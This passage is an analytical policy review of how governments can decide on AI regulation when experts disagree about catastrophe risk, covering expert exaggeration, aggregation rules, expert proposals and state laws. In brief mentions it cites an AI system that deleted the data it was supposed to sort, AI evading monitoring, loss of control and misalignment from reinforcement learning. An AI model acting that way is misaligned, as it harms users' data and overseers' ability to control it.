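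A second adviser can help if the two have different interests. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) describes a result by Marco Battaglini for a decision with two parts. If one expert shares the decision maker's aims on the first part and the other shares them on the second, the decision maker can follow each expert on the part where that expert has no reason to mislead. The result extends to most other patterns of bias, but the decision maker then has to compare both experts' advice on both parts.

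Vespa and Wilson tested this in a laboratory by asking decision makers to pick the one correct point out of 129,600. In the easiest arrangement, just under a quarter of choices were exactly right and many more were close. Performance got worse when each expert's bias affected both parts of the answer, because decision makers treated the parts as unrelated problems. Most experts exaggerated in the direction of their own interest.

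Two rivals arguing over a single number seem to do worse. In *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, Minozzi and Woon (2012) told two senders a true value between −100 and 100. One sender gained if the receiver chose up to 50 points too low, and the other if the receiver chose up to 50 points too high. Groups played 24 or 32 rounds. Of the 66 senders, 49 never sent a message that erred against their own interest, and exaggeration tended to grow. Receivers usually split the difference between the two messages and did worse over time. In groups whose instructions called the senders "lobbyists", senders gave more weight to their own interests at first, but the difference had disappeared by the last round.

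In a later experiment where advisers spoke in turn, Minozzi and Woon (2019) found that decision makers did no better with two opinions than with one. Decision makers recognised the exaggeration and adjusted for it, and they extracted more information than theory predicts. These experiments are good evidence that people exaggerate when they gain from it, though the participants played for small sums and had no professional reputation to lose.

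### Why the median resists, and what it ignores

Some rules, such as setting the panel's figure at the median of the experts' reports, give experts less reason to exaggerate. Suppose each expert has single-peaked preferences, meaning that they have one favourite value for the figure and like the result less the further it is from that value in either direction. An expert who truthfully reports a favourite value above the median cannot raise the median by reporting a higher one, and reporting a value below the median can only move it further from their favourite.

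The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, among rules that treat all experts alike, only median-type rules have this property. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms*, restate his formula as

median(r₁, …, rₙ, α₀, …, αₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the reports and α₀ to αₙ are "phantom votes" fixed in advance. With three experts, phantom votes of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give the ordinary median.

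Phantom votes of 0, 1, 1 and 1 give the highest report, so taking the highest report is one of Moulin's rules, even though the alarmed expert could easily exploit maximin. This is possible because Moulin's experts count as honest when they report the figure they want the panel to adopt, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who wants strict limits wants a figure above 16.7%, whatever they think the risk is. If the other two experts had reported 0.1% and 20%, the third could have raised the median to 20% by reporting 20% instead of 10%, and the government would have chosen strict limits. The median therefore gives full protection only against experts who want the panel's figure to match their own belief.

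Like the pairwise votes between worldviews, the median gives no extra weight to justified alarm. Reports of 0.1%, 3% and 90% have the same median, 3%, as reports of 0.1%, 3% and 10%, even if the 90% is honest and correct.

Laraki and Varloot extend the approach to harms on a scale, such as the strength of a volcanic eruption. For each level, the panel takes the middle estimate of the probability that the harm will stay at or below it. No expert can then move the panel's figure for any level closer to their own estimate by misreporting. But the result may be one expert's whole set of estimates. Laraki and Varloot also propose an alternative that gives every expert a proportional say.

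### Why paying for accuracy is not enough

A scoring rule rewards experts according to their forecast and the outcome. It is "proper" if experts expect the best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, described earlier, is proper because reporting a probability of r while believing p adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty.

Charging experts according to their Brier scores only weakly deters exaggeration by an expert who cares about the law. If the government charged $10,000 times the score, an expert who believed 10% but reported 17% would pay an extra $49 on average, and that report would be enough to change the decision under maximin. Changing the decision under the equal-weight average would take a report of 47%, which would cost the expert an extra $1,369 on average.

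An expert might never have to pay even that charge. The experts in the worked case estimate what the risk would be without new rules. If an exaggerated report leads to strict limits, nobody finds out what would have happened without them, so the expert is not charged for exaggerating. Laraki and Varloot set payments aside for events that are far in the future or potentially catastrophic.

Scoring can give experts a motive to mislead even when they don't care about the decision. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, give the example of a manager who will hire developer A or developer B and uses betting markets to predict whether each would finish a project on time. Bets on the developer who isn't hired are void. The markets say 60% for A and 80% for B, but one expert knows that A's figure should be 70%. The expert can't profit from B's price,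 which is already right. By raising A to 70% and pushing B below that, the expert gets A hired, profits from correcting A's price, and loses nothing on the false bet against B.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they describe. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may lead to social distancing that keeps cases low, which makes the forecast wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that asking for a separate forecast under each policy can make a correct forecast possible. They also prove that ordinary scoring rules still generally fail to give forecasters an incentive to report it.

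Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- *Random choice.* Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that strict honesty requires giving every option some chance of being chosen. The government would then sometimes have to adopt a policy it expected to be worse. It could make that chance tiny, but Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, point out that this makes payments highly variable.
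- *Proxies.* Wang and Pfeiffer would score experts on how well they predict another piece of evidence, such as a signal the decision maker already holds. The proxy has to be checkable and related to the real outcome, which is difficult for an unprecedented catastrophe.
- *Competition.* *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that forecasters have no incentive to steer the choice if one's gain in score is always another's loss.
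- *Recommendations.* The government can ask for advice on which option to choose. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring a recommendation against an outside measure, whether or not the decision maker follows it.
- *Compensation.* Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to predict rain. The mayor can pay the forecaster enough to cancel this interest.

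Only compensation deals directly with experts who already want a particular result, like the alarmed expert in the worked case. But the government needs to know how much each expert cares, and voters may object to paying people because a law went against them.

Teschner and colleagues tested how often people manipulate in practice. In their first experiment, 398 participants traded alone in two markets that predicted draws from two urns, knowing exactly what each urn held. When trading couldn't affect which urn was used, prices pointed to the worse urn 17.4% of the time. This rose to 21.8% when the higher price decided the choice. Choosing partly at random barely reduced the rate of misleading prices, to 21.5%, and raised the share of wrong choices to 40.2%.

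In a second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and the researchers found no significant manipulation. This result is encouraging but too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. Participants also had no stake in the decision beyond their trading profits.

### Reputation, and evidence from the Federal Reserve

Experts may also adjust their estimates to protect or build a reputation. An unknown forecaster gains little by agreeing with everyone else, but could become famous by giving an extreme figure that turns out right. An established expert may prefer to stay close to colleagues' estimates, because a mistake everybody made is easier to excuse. The first motive makes a panel look more divided than it is, and the second makes it look more united. Anonymous answers, as in the Delphi study of AI risks, weaken both motives.

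Some of the best field evidence comes from the committee that sets US interest rates. All its members submit forecasts, but only some vote. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who favoured tighter policy predicted higher inflation than the consensus, and those who favoured looser policy predicted lower inflation. One would expect this if non-voters used their forecasts to gain influence.

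There are also innocent explanations. A member who honestly expects high inflation will want higher interest rates, and some members may be forecasting what would happen if the committee ignored their advice. The difference between voters and non-voters makes a purely honest explanation less likely, but the groups also differ in other ways. The Federal Reserve's governors always vote, while most presidents of its regional banks take turns. Eichler and Lähner's *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts* found that, in forecasts from 1992 to 2004, governors predicted lower inflation and higher unemployment than the presidents did. The presidents' forecasts also had a regional bias, stronger among non-voters and in the year before a president's election. That pattern suggests career motives, although it can't show what any individual believed.

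### Suspicion about AI experts

Many people suspect that AI experts exaggerate, but apparently no study has tested whether their stated probabilities differ from their beliefs. People on every side may have reasons to misstate the risk. Company executives who play down the danger may want to avoid regulation, while those who stress it may want to impress investors or burden smaller rivals with rules. Campaigners for and against regulation both raise money from people who fear the other outcome. A safety researcher's grants may depend on the risk looking serious, and a sceptic can build a career on calling others alarmist.

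None of these motives shows that an estimate is false. People also choose employers and causes because of what they already believe. A government that discounted only one side's estimates because of motive would introduce its own bias.

To get better evidence of exaggeration, a decision maker could ask the same experts for both anonymous and public estimates, or for estimates before and after announcing the decision rule. A cluster of estimates just above a known threshold, such as 17% under maximin, would also be suspicious.

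### Safeguards and what they cost

- *Trimming.* The government drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging. With three experts this leaves the median, so a lone expert with a correct warning has no effect.
- *Weight caps.* Under the earlier rule that limits any view to half the weight, the alarmed expert would need to report above 30.3%, compared with 16.7% under maximin. The cap makes exaggeration harder but doesn't prevent it, and it limits honest experts equally. A larger panel also helps, since one of ten equally weighted experts can move the average by at most 10 percentage points.
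- *Reasons.* *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable evidence, which people can withhold but not fake. Asking for data and test results moves a discussion towards the second kind. It takes time, and it favours experts whose case is easy to document.
- *Component estimates.* The government asks for the probability of each step towards a catastrophe. This helps if it can check some of the steps against evidence. Otherwise, it may make exaggeration harder to see. An expert who believes three steps have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, or 10% overall, can pass the maximin threshold by reporting 60%, 48% and 60%.
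- *Disclosure of interests.* Officials can allow for biases they know about. But if they discount everyone with a declared interest, honest experts will have to exaggerate to be heard. Excluding such people altogether could cost the panel those who know the technology best.
- *Separating roles.* One group gives the estimates, and another chooses the rule without seeing them. The second group can seal its choice and publish it afterwards, so that experts don't know which number to aim for and officials can't pick a rule to suit the answers. The public can't scrutinise the rule until after the decision, and secrecy hides only the threshold. An expert who wants strict limits still knows that a higher number is more likely to help.

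## AI policies proposed as good under rival views of the risk

A government that doubts its experts' numbers might prefer policies that don't depend on them. Several authors have looked for such AI policies. They all accept that the experts will not come to agree, but they recommend different policies, partly because they use different decision rules, often without naming them.

### The case against compromise

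*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes two camps. One expects "superintelligence", AI so far beyond human ability that people may lose control of it. The other, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people still in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor think a friendlier debate would not resolve the disagreement, because the camps also differ in how they judge evidence.

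The two views of AI risk call for opposite policies. Nonproliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI, through measures such as licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. These limits help if superintelligence is coming, because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. But if AI is a normal technology, the same limits concentrate power in a few companies, and a flaw in a model that everybody relies on can do damage everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that compromise between the two approaches is unlikely to work.

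That conclusion holds only if half-strength limits give much less than half the protection of full limits. Suppose full limits lose 100 if the normal-technology camp is right and nothing if the other camp is, while open access loses nothing in the first case and 100 in the second. If half-strength limits have half of each effect, they lose 50 either way, which makes them the best of the three options under both maximin and minimax regret. Narayanan and Kapoor offer reasons to expect weaker protection than that: the know-how is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and malicious developers can ignore a licence. Limits that are easy to evade might then concentrate the market without containing anything. Someone who thought enforcement was feasible could still favour a compromise.

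They also reject expected-value reasoning. In their view, a well-founded probability comes from either similar past events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and AI catastrophe has neither. It may even be uncertain whether a policy would help or harm. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements settled the matter. This comparison seems to conflict with their prediction that evidence is unlikely to resolve the dispute, though both could be true if the evidence comes late or only one camp accepts it.

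Narayanan and Kapoor recommend three principles instead:

- *Pluralism.* Governments should avoid restrictions on freedom that people with different values could reasonably reject. This works much like the earlier unanimity rule with no new rules as the fallback, which let the sceptic veto even testing duties.
- *Robustness.* Policies should help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions are wrong. An option passes this test if it is no worse than doing nothing under any view. Testing duties fail it under the sceptic's view.
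- *Reducing uncertainty.* Governments should fund research into how criminals actually use AI, monitor failures, and tell researchers what evidence would affect policy. This is an appeal to the value of information.

### Measures called "no regret"

Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, into four groups. They describe the first three as "no regret" policies.

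| Group | Examples | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger institutions | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Groundwork for defence and policy | Research on risks, transparency from developers, technical experts in government | Still helps |
| Direct protections | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
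| Spreading power and access | Competition, open model releases, several regulators instead of one | May make AI harder to control |

"No regret" here means that nobody should end up wishing the government had done nothing. A no-regret measure can still have regret in the minimax regret sense, because it can be better than nothing under every view but much worse than the best measure.

The fourth group of policies fails the paper's own robustness test because these policies could do harm if the paper's assumptions are wrong. The paper still recommends pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course, which would be hard after an open release. This means acting on a best guess, which is closer to expected-value reasoning than to robustness.

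Kapoor and Narayanan defended resilience in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who had accepted their economic forecasts but argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They argue that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm themselves, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't oppose every such intervention. They rank testing models before release as one of the less extraordinary ones, and they call US export controls on chips modest.

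Their main objection is that limits on AI would have to keep getting stricter. Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously costly, but it could control enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would use those months to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids.

Their precedent is software security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that found flaws at superhuman scale were freely available for years, and defenders made good use of them. This precedent is a good guide to attacks that a society can survive and learn from, but a much weaker guide to a catastrophe that allows no second attempt.

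Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the executive branch can restrict a few companies on its own.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation based on a similar position. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They want a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, but don't say what share each defence should get. Such a portfolio is a form of diversification, like splitting a budget between worldviews. They also plan to test repeatedly whether AI can conduct open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. Regular tests like these could help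 both camps find out sooner if one of them is wrong.

### Maximin as an argument for regulation

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, had answered an earlier version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. He objected that their principle about freedom would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He argued that policymakers should use maximin when a new technology brings a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can measure it precisely. He concluded that this rule favoured meaningful regulation over leaving the industry alone or waiting to see. He supported a California safety bill then under debate as a small first step.

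Tokson describes maximin as choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Taken literally, this rule doesn't support the regulation he favors. In the worked case, a catastrophe can still happen under strict limits, so the worst-case loss is 1,000 with no new rules, 1,010 with testing duties and 1,060 with strict limits. Under this rule, the government should therefore do nothing. Maximin supports regulation only if the government compares expected losses across a set of views, which requires at least rough probabilities.

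Tokson thinks experts can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by breaking it into steps, estimating the probability of each from precedents, and multiplying the results. The precedents for AI becoming more capable than people include games that machines already win. For misalignment, he mentions a system that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it all. For extinction, he points to the species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. This answers the claim that history offers no guide at all, but experts may still disagree about which precedents to use. The product is also correct only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

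A harder problem for maximin is that strict limits might carry a catastrophic risk of their own, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Suppose the limits leave a whole economy dependent on one company's model, and there is a probability q that this leads to a separate disaster costing 1,000. The expected loss of strict limits becomes

60 + 200p + 1,000q.

Maximin recommends testing duties when the worst expected loss of strict limits exceeds 135, the worst expected loss of testing duties. This happens once q exceeds 2.5% if the 25% view and a high q could both be right, or about 7.5% if only the sceptic believes in the second disaster.

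Maximin therefore supports strict limits only while the danger from the limits stays small. Applying it requires a number for "small", which Narayanan and Kapoor don't give. When either choice could lead to catastrophe, the decision also depends on which one has the more alarming worst-case estimate, which gives both camps a reason to exaggerate.

Tokson's argument against waiting is stronger. A government that postpones a decision has chosen no new rules for the time being, which is the worst option under maximin in the worked case. But this only supports doing something in the meantime, and Narayanan and Kapoor's reporting duties and early warning systems would meet that requirement. The dispute is over whether governments may restrict developers before anyone has shown harm. Tokson allows that regulation could be wrong if the likely benefits of innovation outweigh the harms. That exception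 comes from cost-benefit analysis and is inconsistent with strict maximin.

### What the two camps agreed on

Narayanan and Kapoor have also worked with some of their strongest opponents. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities then grow explosively. A workshop that July tried to find strong near-term disagreements between the camps and failed. The result was Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025. Its authors agreed on several measures:

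- Developers and users should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and nobody should give current systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure, weapons or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, with legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow AI development and look out for a secret "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in capability as AI improves itself.
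- AI should spread through the economy, because people benefit from it and defenders can use it.

This is an incompletely theorised agreement, as described earlier. The statement omits capability limits, licensing and rules on open-weight models, the issues on which the camps' policies conflict. The authors also do not agree on what a government should do if it discovers an intelligence explosion. They all want more alignment research, but *AI 2027* describes it as essential for the most advanced systems because it predicts that other controls will fail against them.

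The agreement also depended on similar short-term forecasts. Both camps thought that "strong AGI", AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

A year later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had changed its mind. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all its authors on the update expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kapoor and his co-authors published their case for institutional reform on the same day.

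The shared measures still make sense if the shorter forecast is right, but there may be little time to put them in place. A government that needs three years to recruit technical staff would be too late. Two of the people who wrote the joint statement now want more than it contains. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call slowing capability advances extremely necessary and urgent.

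### Twenty options and five futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tested policies against scenarios instead of asking opponents what they could accept. In CFG's *AI Preparedness*, the five futures are:

- Plateau: progress slows.
- Big AI: a few firms dominate.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete over AI.
- Diplomacy: an incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international cooperation.
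- Takeoff: AI automates its own development.

The researchers began with more than forty proposals. Evaluators rated each for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each proposal and voted for their top ten. CFG kept twenty that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged a proposal as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw significant downsides in particular scenarios.

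Some of the twenty proposals would fit easily into the joint statement, such as hiring AI experts into government at near-industry pay and funding safety science. Others are about European competitiveness, including faster permits for data centres and a single European capital market. CFG rates the capital market as critical in Big AI and Arms Race, essential in Takeoff, important in Diplomacy, and valuable but less urgent in Plateau. It also rates the proposal as low in political tractability and high in difficulty.

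The implied rule is satisficing. This exercise relied on evaluators' judgements rather than a simulation like the Colorado River study's, so a high score shows that the evaluators expected a policy to work. The scores also depend on the goal, which was to strengthen Europe's position. More computing power helps Europe in an arms race, but someone who fears a takeoff might think it makes one more likely.

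CFG also prioritized tractable options over those that were politically difficult or useful mainly in one scenario. This could exclude the measures a government would need in the worst scenario. CFG warns against picking items from the list, because some depend on others and partial implementation may not bring partial results. The package is therefore less robust than its individual measures appear, since a government may well be able to adopt only part of it.

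In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on goals rather than policy measures. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to build that way of living. If both are necessary under every view of the risk, working towards them makes sense whichever view is right. But people who share these goals can still disagree about nonproliferation, because some think it would stabilise the world and others think it would take power away from ordinary people.

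### Commitments that depend on a capability

Experts can also keep their own forecasts and agree on a conditional commitment, in which a developer or government decides in advance what it will do if AI reaches a certain capability. Sceptics can accept a severe response because they don't expect it to be needed. Experts who are more worried expect the response to be triggered, so they can accept waiting for it. The joint statement came close to such a commitment when Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their framework would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

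Suppose the government in the worked case passes a law that imposes strict limits only if a test gives an alarming result. The test is free, immediate and right 90% of the time, like the trial considered earlier.

| Option | View of 0.1% | View of 3% | View of 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1 | 30 | 250 | 140 |
| Testing duties | 10.5 | 25 | 135 | 25 |
| Strict limits | 60.2 | 66 | 110 | 59.2 |
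| Strict limits if the test raises the alarm | 6.9 | 33.6 | 124 | **14** |

The sceptic and the most worried expert both prefer the conditional law to testing duties, and it has the smallest maximum regret. The expert in the middle prefers testing duties, and maximin still selects unconditional strict limits. The conditional law's advantage depends on how quickly the result arrives as well as how accurate it is. If the government has no rules while it waits, the most worried expert goes back to preferring testing duties once the result takes more than about 9% of the period, or ten months out of ten years.

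The camps also have to agree on the test, and *AI 2027* may differ on this from Narayanan and Kapoor, who think strong AGI can develop only through long contact with the real world. A laboratory result might therefore not persuade them.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter conditional commitment in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It calls for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. An ordinary conditional commitment lets development continue when the evidence is unclear, but OpenAI's version would stop it. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do, so a sceptic who expects monitoring to keep up should expect the limit to hold development back very little.

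OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of n words,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(each word, given the words before it),

perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words (or, more precisely, pieces of words), so lower is better. The measurement comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

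Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not propose a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but until somebody specifies those three things, developers with different forecasts could all endorse the proposal without agreeing on anything definite.

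Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offers to collaborate on shared measures and publishes his company's figures, but he sees three drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit. The first is that it misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers train a model on tasks such as writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

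The second drawback is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen and his co-authors share this worry and give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and would therefore predict ordinary text badly. Kaplan's third concern is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

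Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would not prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true at the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing development, and could form part of a larger scheme.

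Better measurements might answer these objections to the trigger, but someone would still have to verify the measurements, since each company has an interest in the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk assessors have. That would help if other developers did the same and the evaluators could publish unfavorable findings.

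### If the most worried view is right

The measures that everyone accepts may not be enough. Suppose a package of them causes 5 units of loss, prevents 6 units of ordinary harm such as fraud, and removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. Its expected loss is 900p − 1, which is lower than with no new rules under all three views, so even the sceptic can support it. But if the 25% view is right, the expected loss is 224, which is 114 more than under strict limits. The package would have to remove about 56% of the risk to match them.

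Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity, to protect against misaligned AI as well, but *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. On its assumptions, the measures both camps support are useful mainly because they give warning and prepare governments to act on it.

If the government starts with the package and switches to strict limits after a good warning, the warning must come within the first 22% of the period for the plan to do as well as testing duties from the start. Agreement between the camps also doesn't guarantee that a policy will be adopted. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan note that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers, though both camps support all three.

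A government can adopt the shared measures immediately and keep debating the rest. But if it adopts only the shared measures, it in effect lets sceptics choose the policy, because a measure is shared only if it is worth having even when the risk of catastrophe is close to zero.

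## What official AI reports and laws did about the disagreement

Governments and legislatures have had to write reports and laws about risks that AI experts disagree on. Almost none of these documents names a decision rule, so this section's comparisons with decision rules are interpretations, except where a text names a principle itself.

### The International AI Safety Report and the evidence dilemma

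After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), acknowledges that its 96 contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

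The contributors record their disagreement in words. One disagreement is about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back. Some experts consider it implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think its severity warrants attention. The summary doesn't give probabilities or the number of experts who hold each opinion. These opinions resemble a set of probabilities without weights, but their boundaries are too vague for any of the rules to use. "Modest" could mean 1% or 10%, and those two figures lead to different laws in the worked case.

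Bengio also describes an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk if capabilities jump suddenly. The contributors recommend no policy.

In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) added forecasts and four scenarios for AI capabilities, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. They also became more critical of acting early, which they now say could entrench ineffective measures or even do harm. Acting too early, like waiting too long, can therefore be hard to reverse.

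A government can often regulate while it learns more, so the dilemma is less stark than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues describe measures that would fit this approach, including incident reporting and tests for dangerous capabilities. They also favour layering safeguards so that one failure need not be disastrous. This is closer to robust decision making than to any rule for picking a single best policy.

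### California's vetoed bill and its expert report

California's legislature had already tried a more precautionary approach. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, but it didn't specify how probable the harm had to be for the risk to count as unreasonable. The state could have sued developers for violations.

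Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost when smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence. His objection was largely about whether the policy would work, which can matter as much as the probability of catastrophe.

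Newsom then asked three academic leaders for advice, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the following June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They build on Bengio's assessment and state plainly that experts disagree on the probability of severe harm. But they describe the more worried experts as expecting that societal-scale harm could arise within months, whereas Bengio wrote of years in his key findings.

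Bommasani and colleagues make no attempt to settle the probability. They recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information for later decisions:

- Developers would publish information about their models and safety practices.
- The law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models.
- Developers or users would report harmful incidents after release.
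- Officials would revise the thresholds that decide which companies the rules cover.

This argument relies mainly on the value of information. It is also an argument for keeping options open, because Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices about a technology can be hard to undo.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues that governments should not wait for observed harm. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody needs to see explode to predict that it would cause great damage. The report accepts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence. It also cites the tobacco industry's suppression of research to argue that someone independent should check what companies report.

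They also advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what society already faces from older technologies such as search engines. Marginal risk is the right quantity for estimating the benefit of an AI law, because the law can't remove a risk that would exist without AI. But focusing on it won't make the experts agree if the added risk is what they disagree about.

### From liability to disclosure

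In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which adopted much of this advice. New York made a similar change. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations.

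| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same developers as SB 53 |
| Before release | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published safety framework and a report on the model | Similar published documents |
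| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It doesn't require independent audits. Its fines are small compared with those in SB 1047. A company with $500 million in revenue could pay at most $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue, for one violation, whereas the developer of a $100 million model could have paid around $10 million under SB 1047.

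Disclosure appeals to legislators because it imposes only a small loss whichever expert is right. Suppose a disclosure law in the worked case imposes a loss of 2 units and reduces the risk by a twentieth because some companies become more careful. Its expected loss is then 2 + 950p.

| Option | View of 0.1% | View of 3% | View of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | **1** | 30 | 250 |
| Disclosure | 3.0 | 30.5 | 239.5 |
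| Testing duties | 10.5 | **25** | 135 |
| Strict limits | 60.2 | 66 | **110** |

Disclosure leaves the sceptic only about 2 units worse off than no new rules would. But if the most worried expert is right, the expected loss under disclosure is more than twice that under strict limits.

On these figures, disclosure is never the best option. It is better than no new rules only when the risk is above 4%, but testing duties are better than disclosure whenever the risk is above 1.8%. Disclosure would have to remove more than a tenth of the risk to be worth choosing for its direct effects, so the case for it depends on the evidence it produces.

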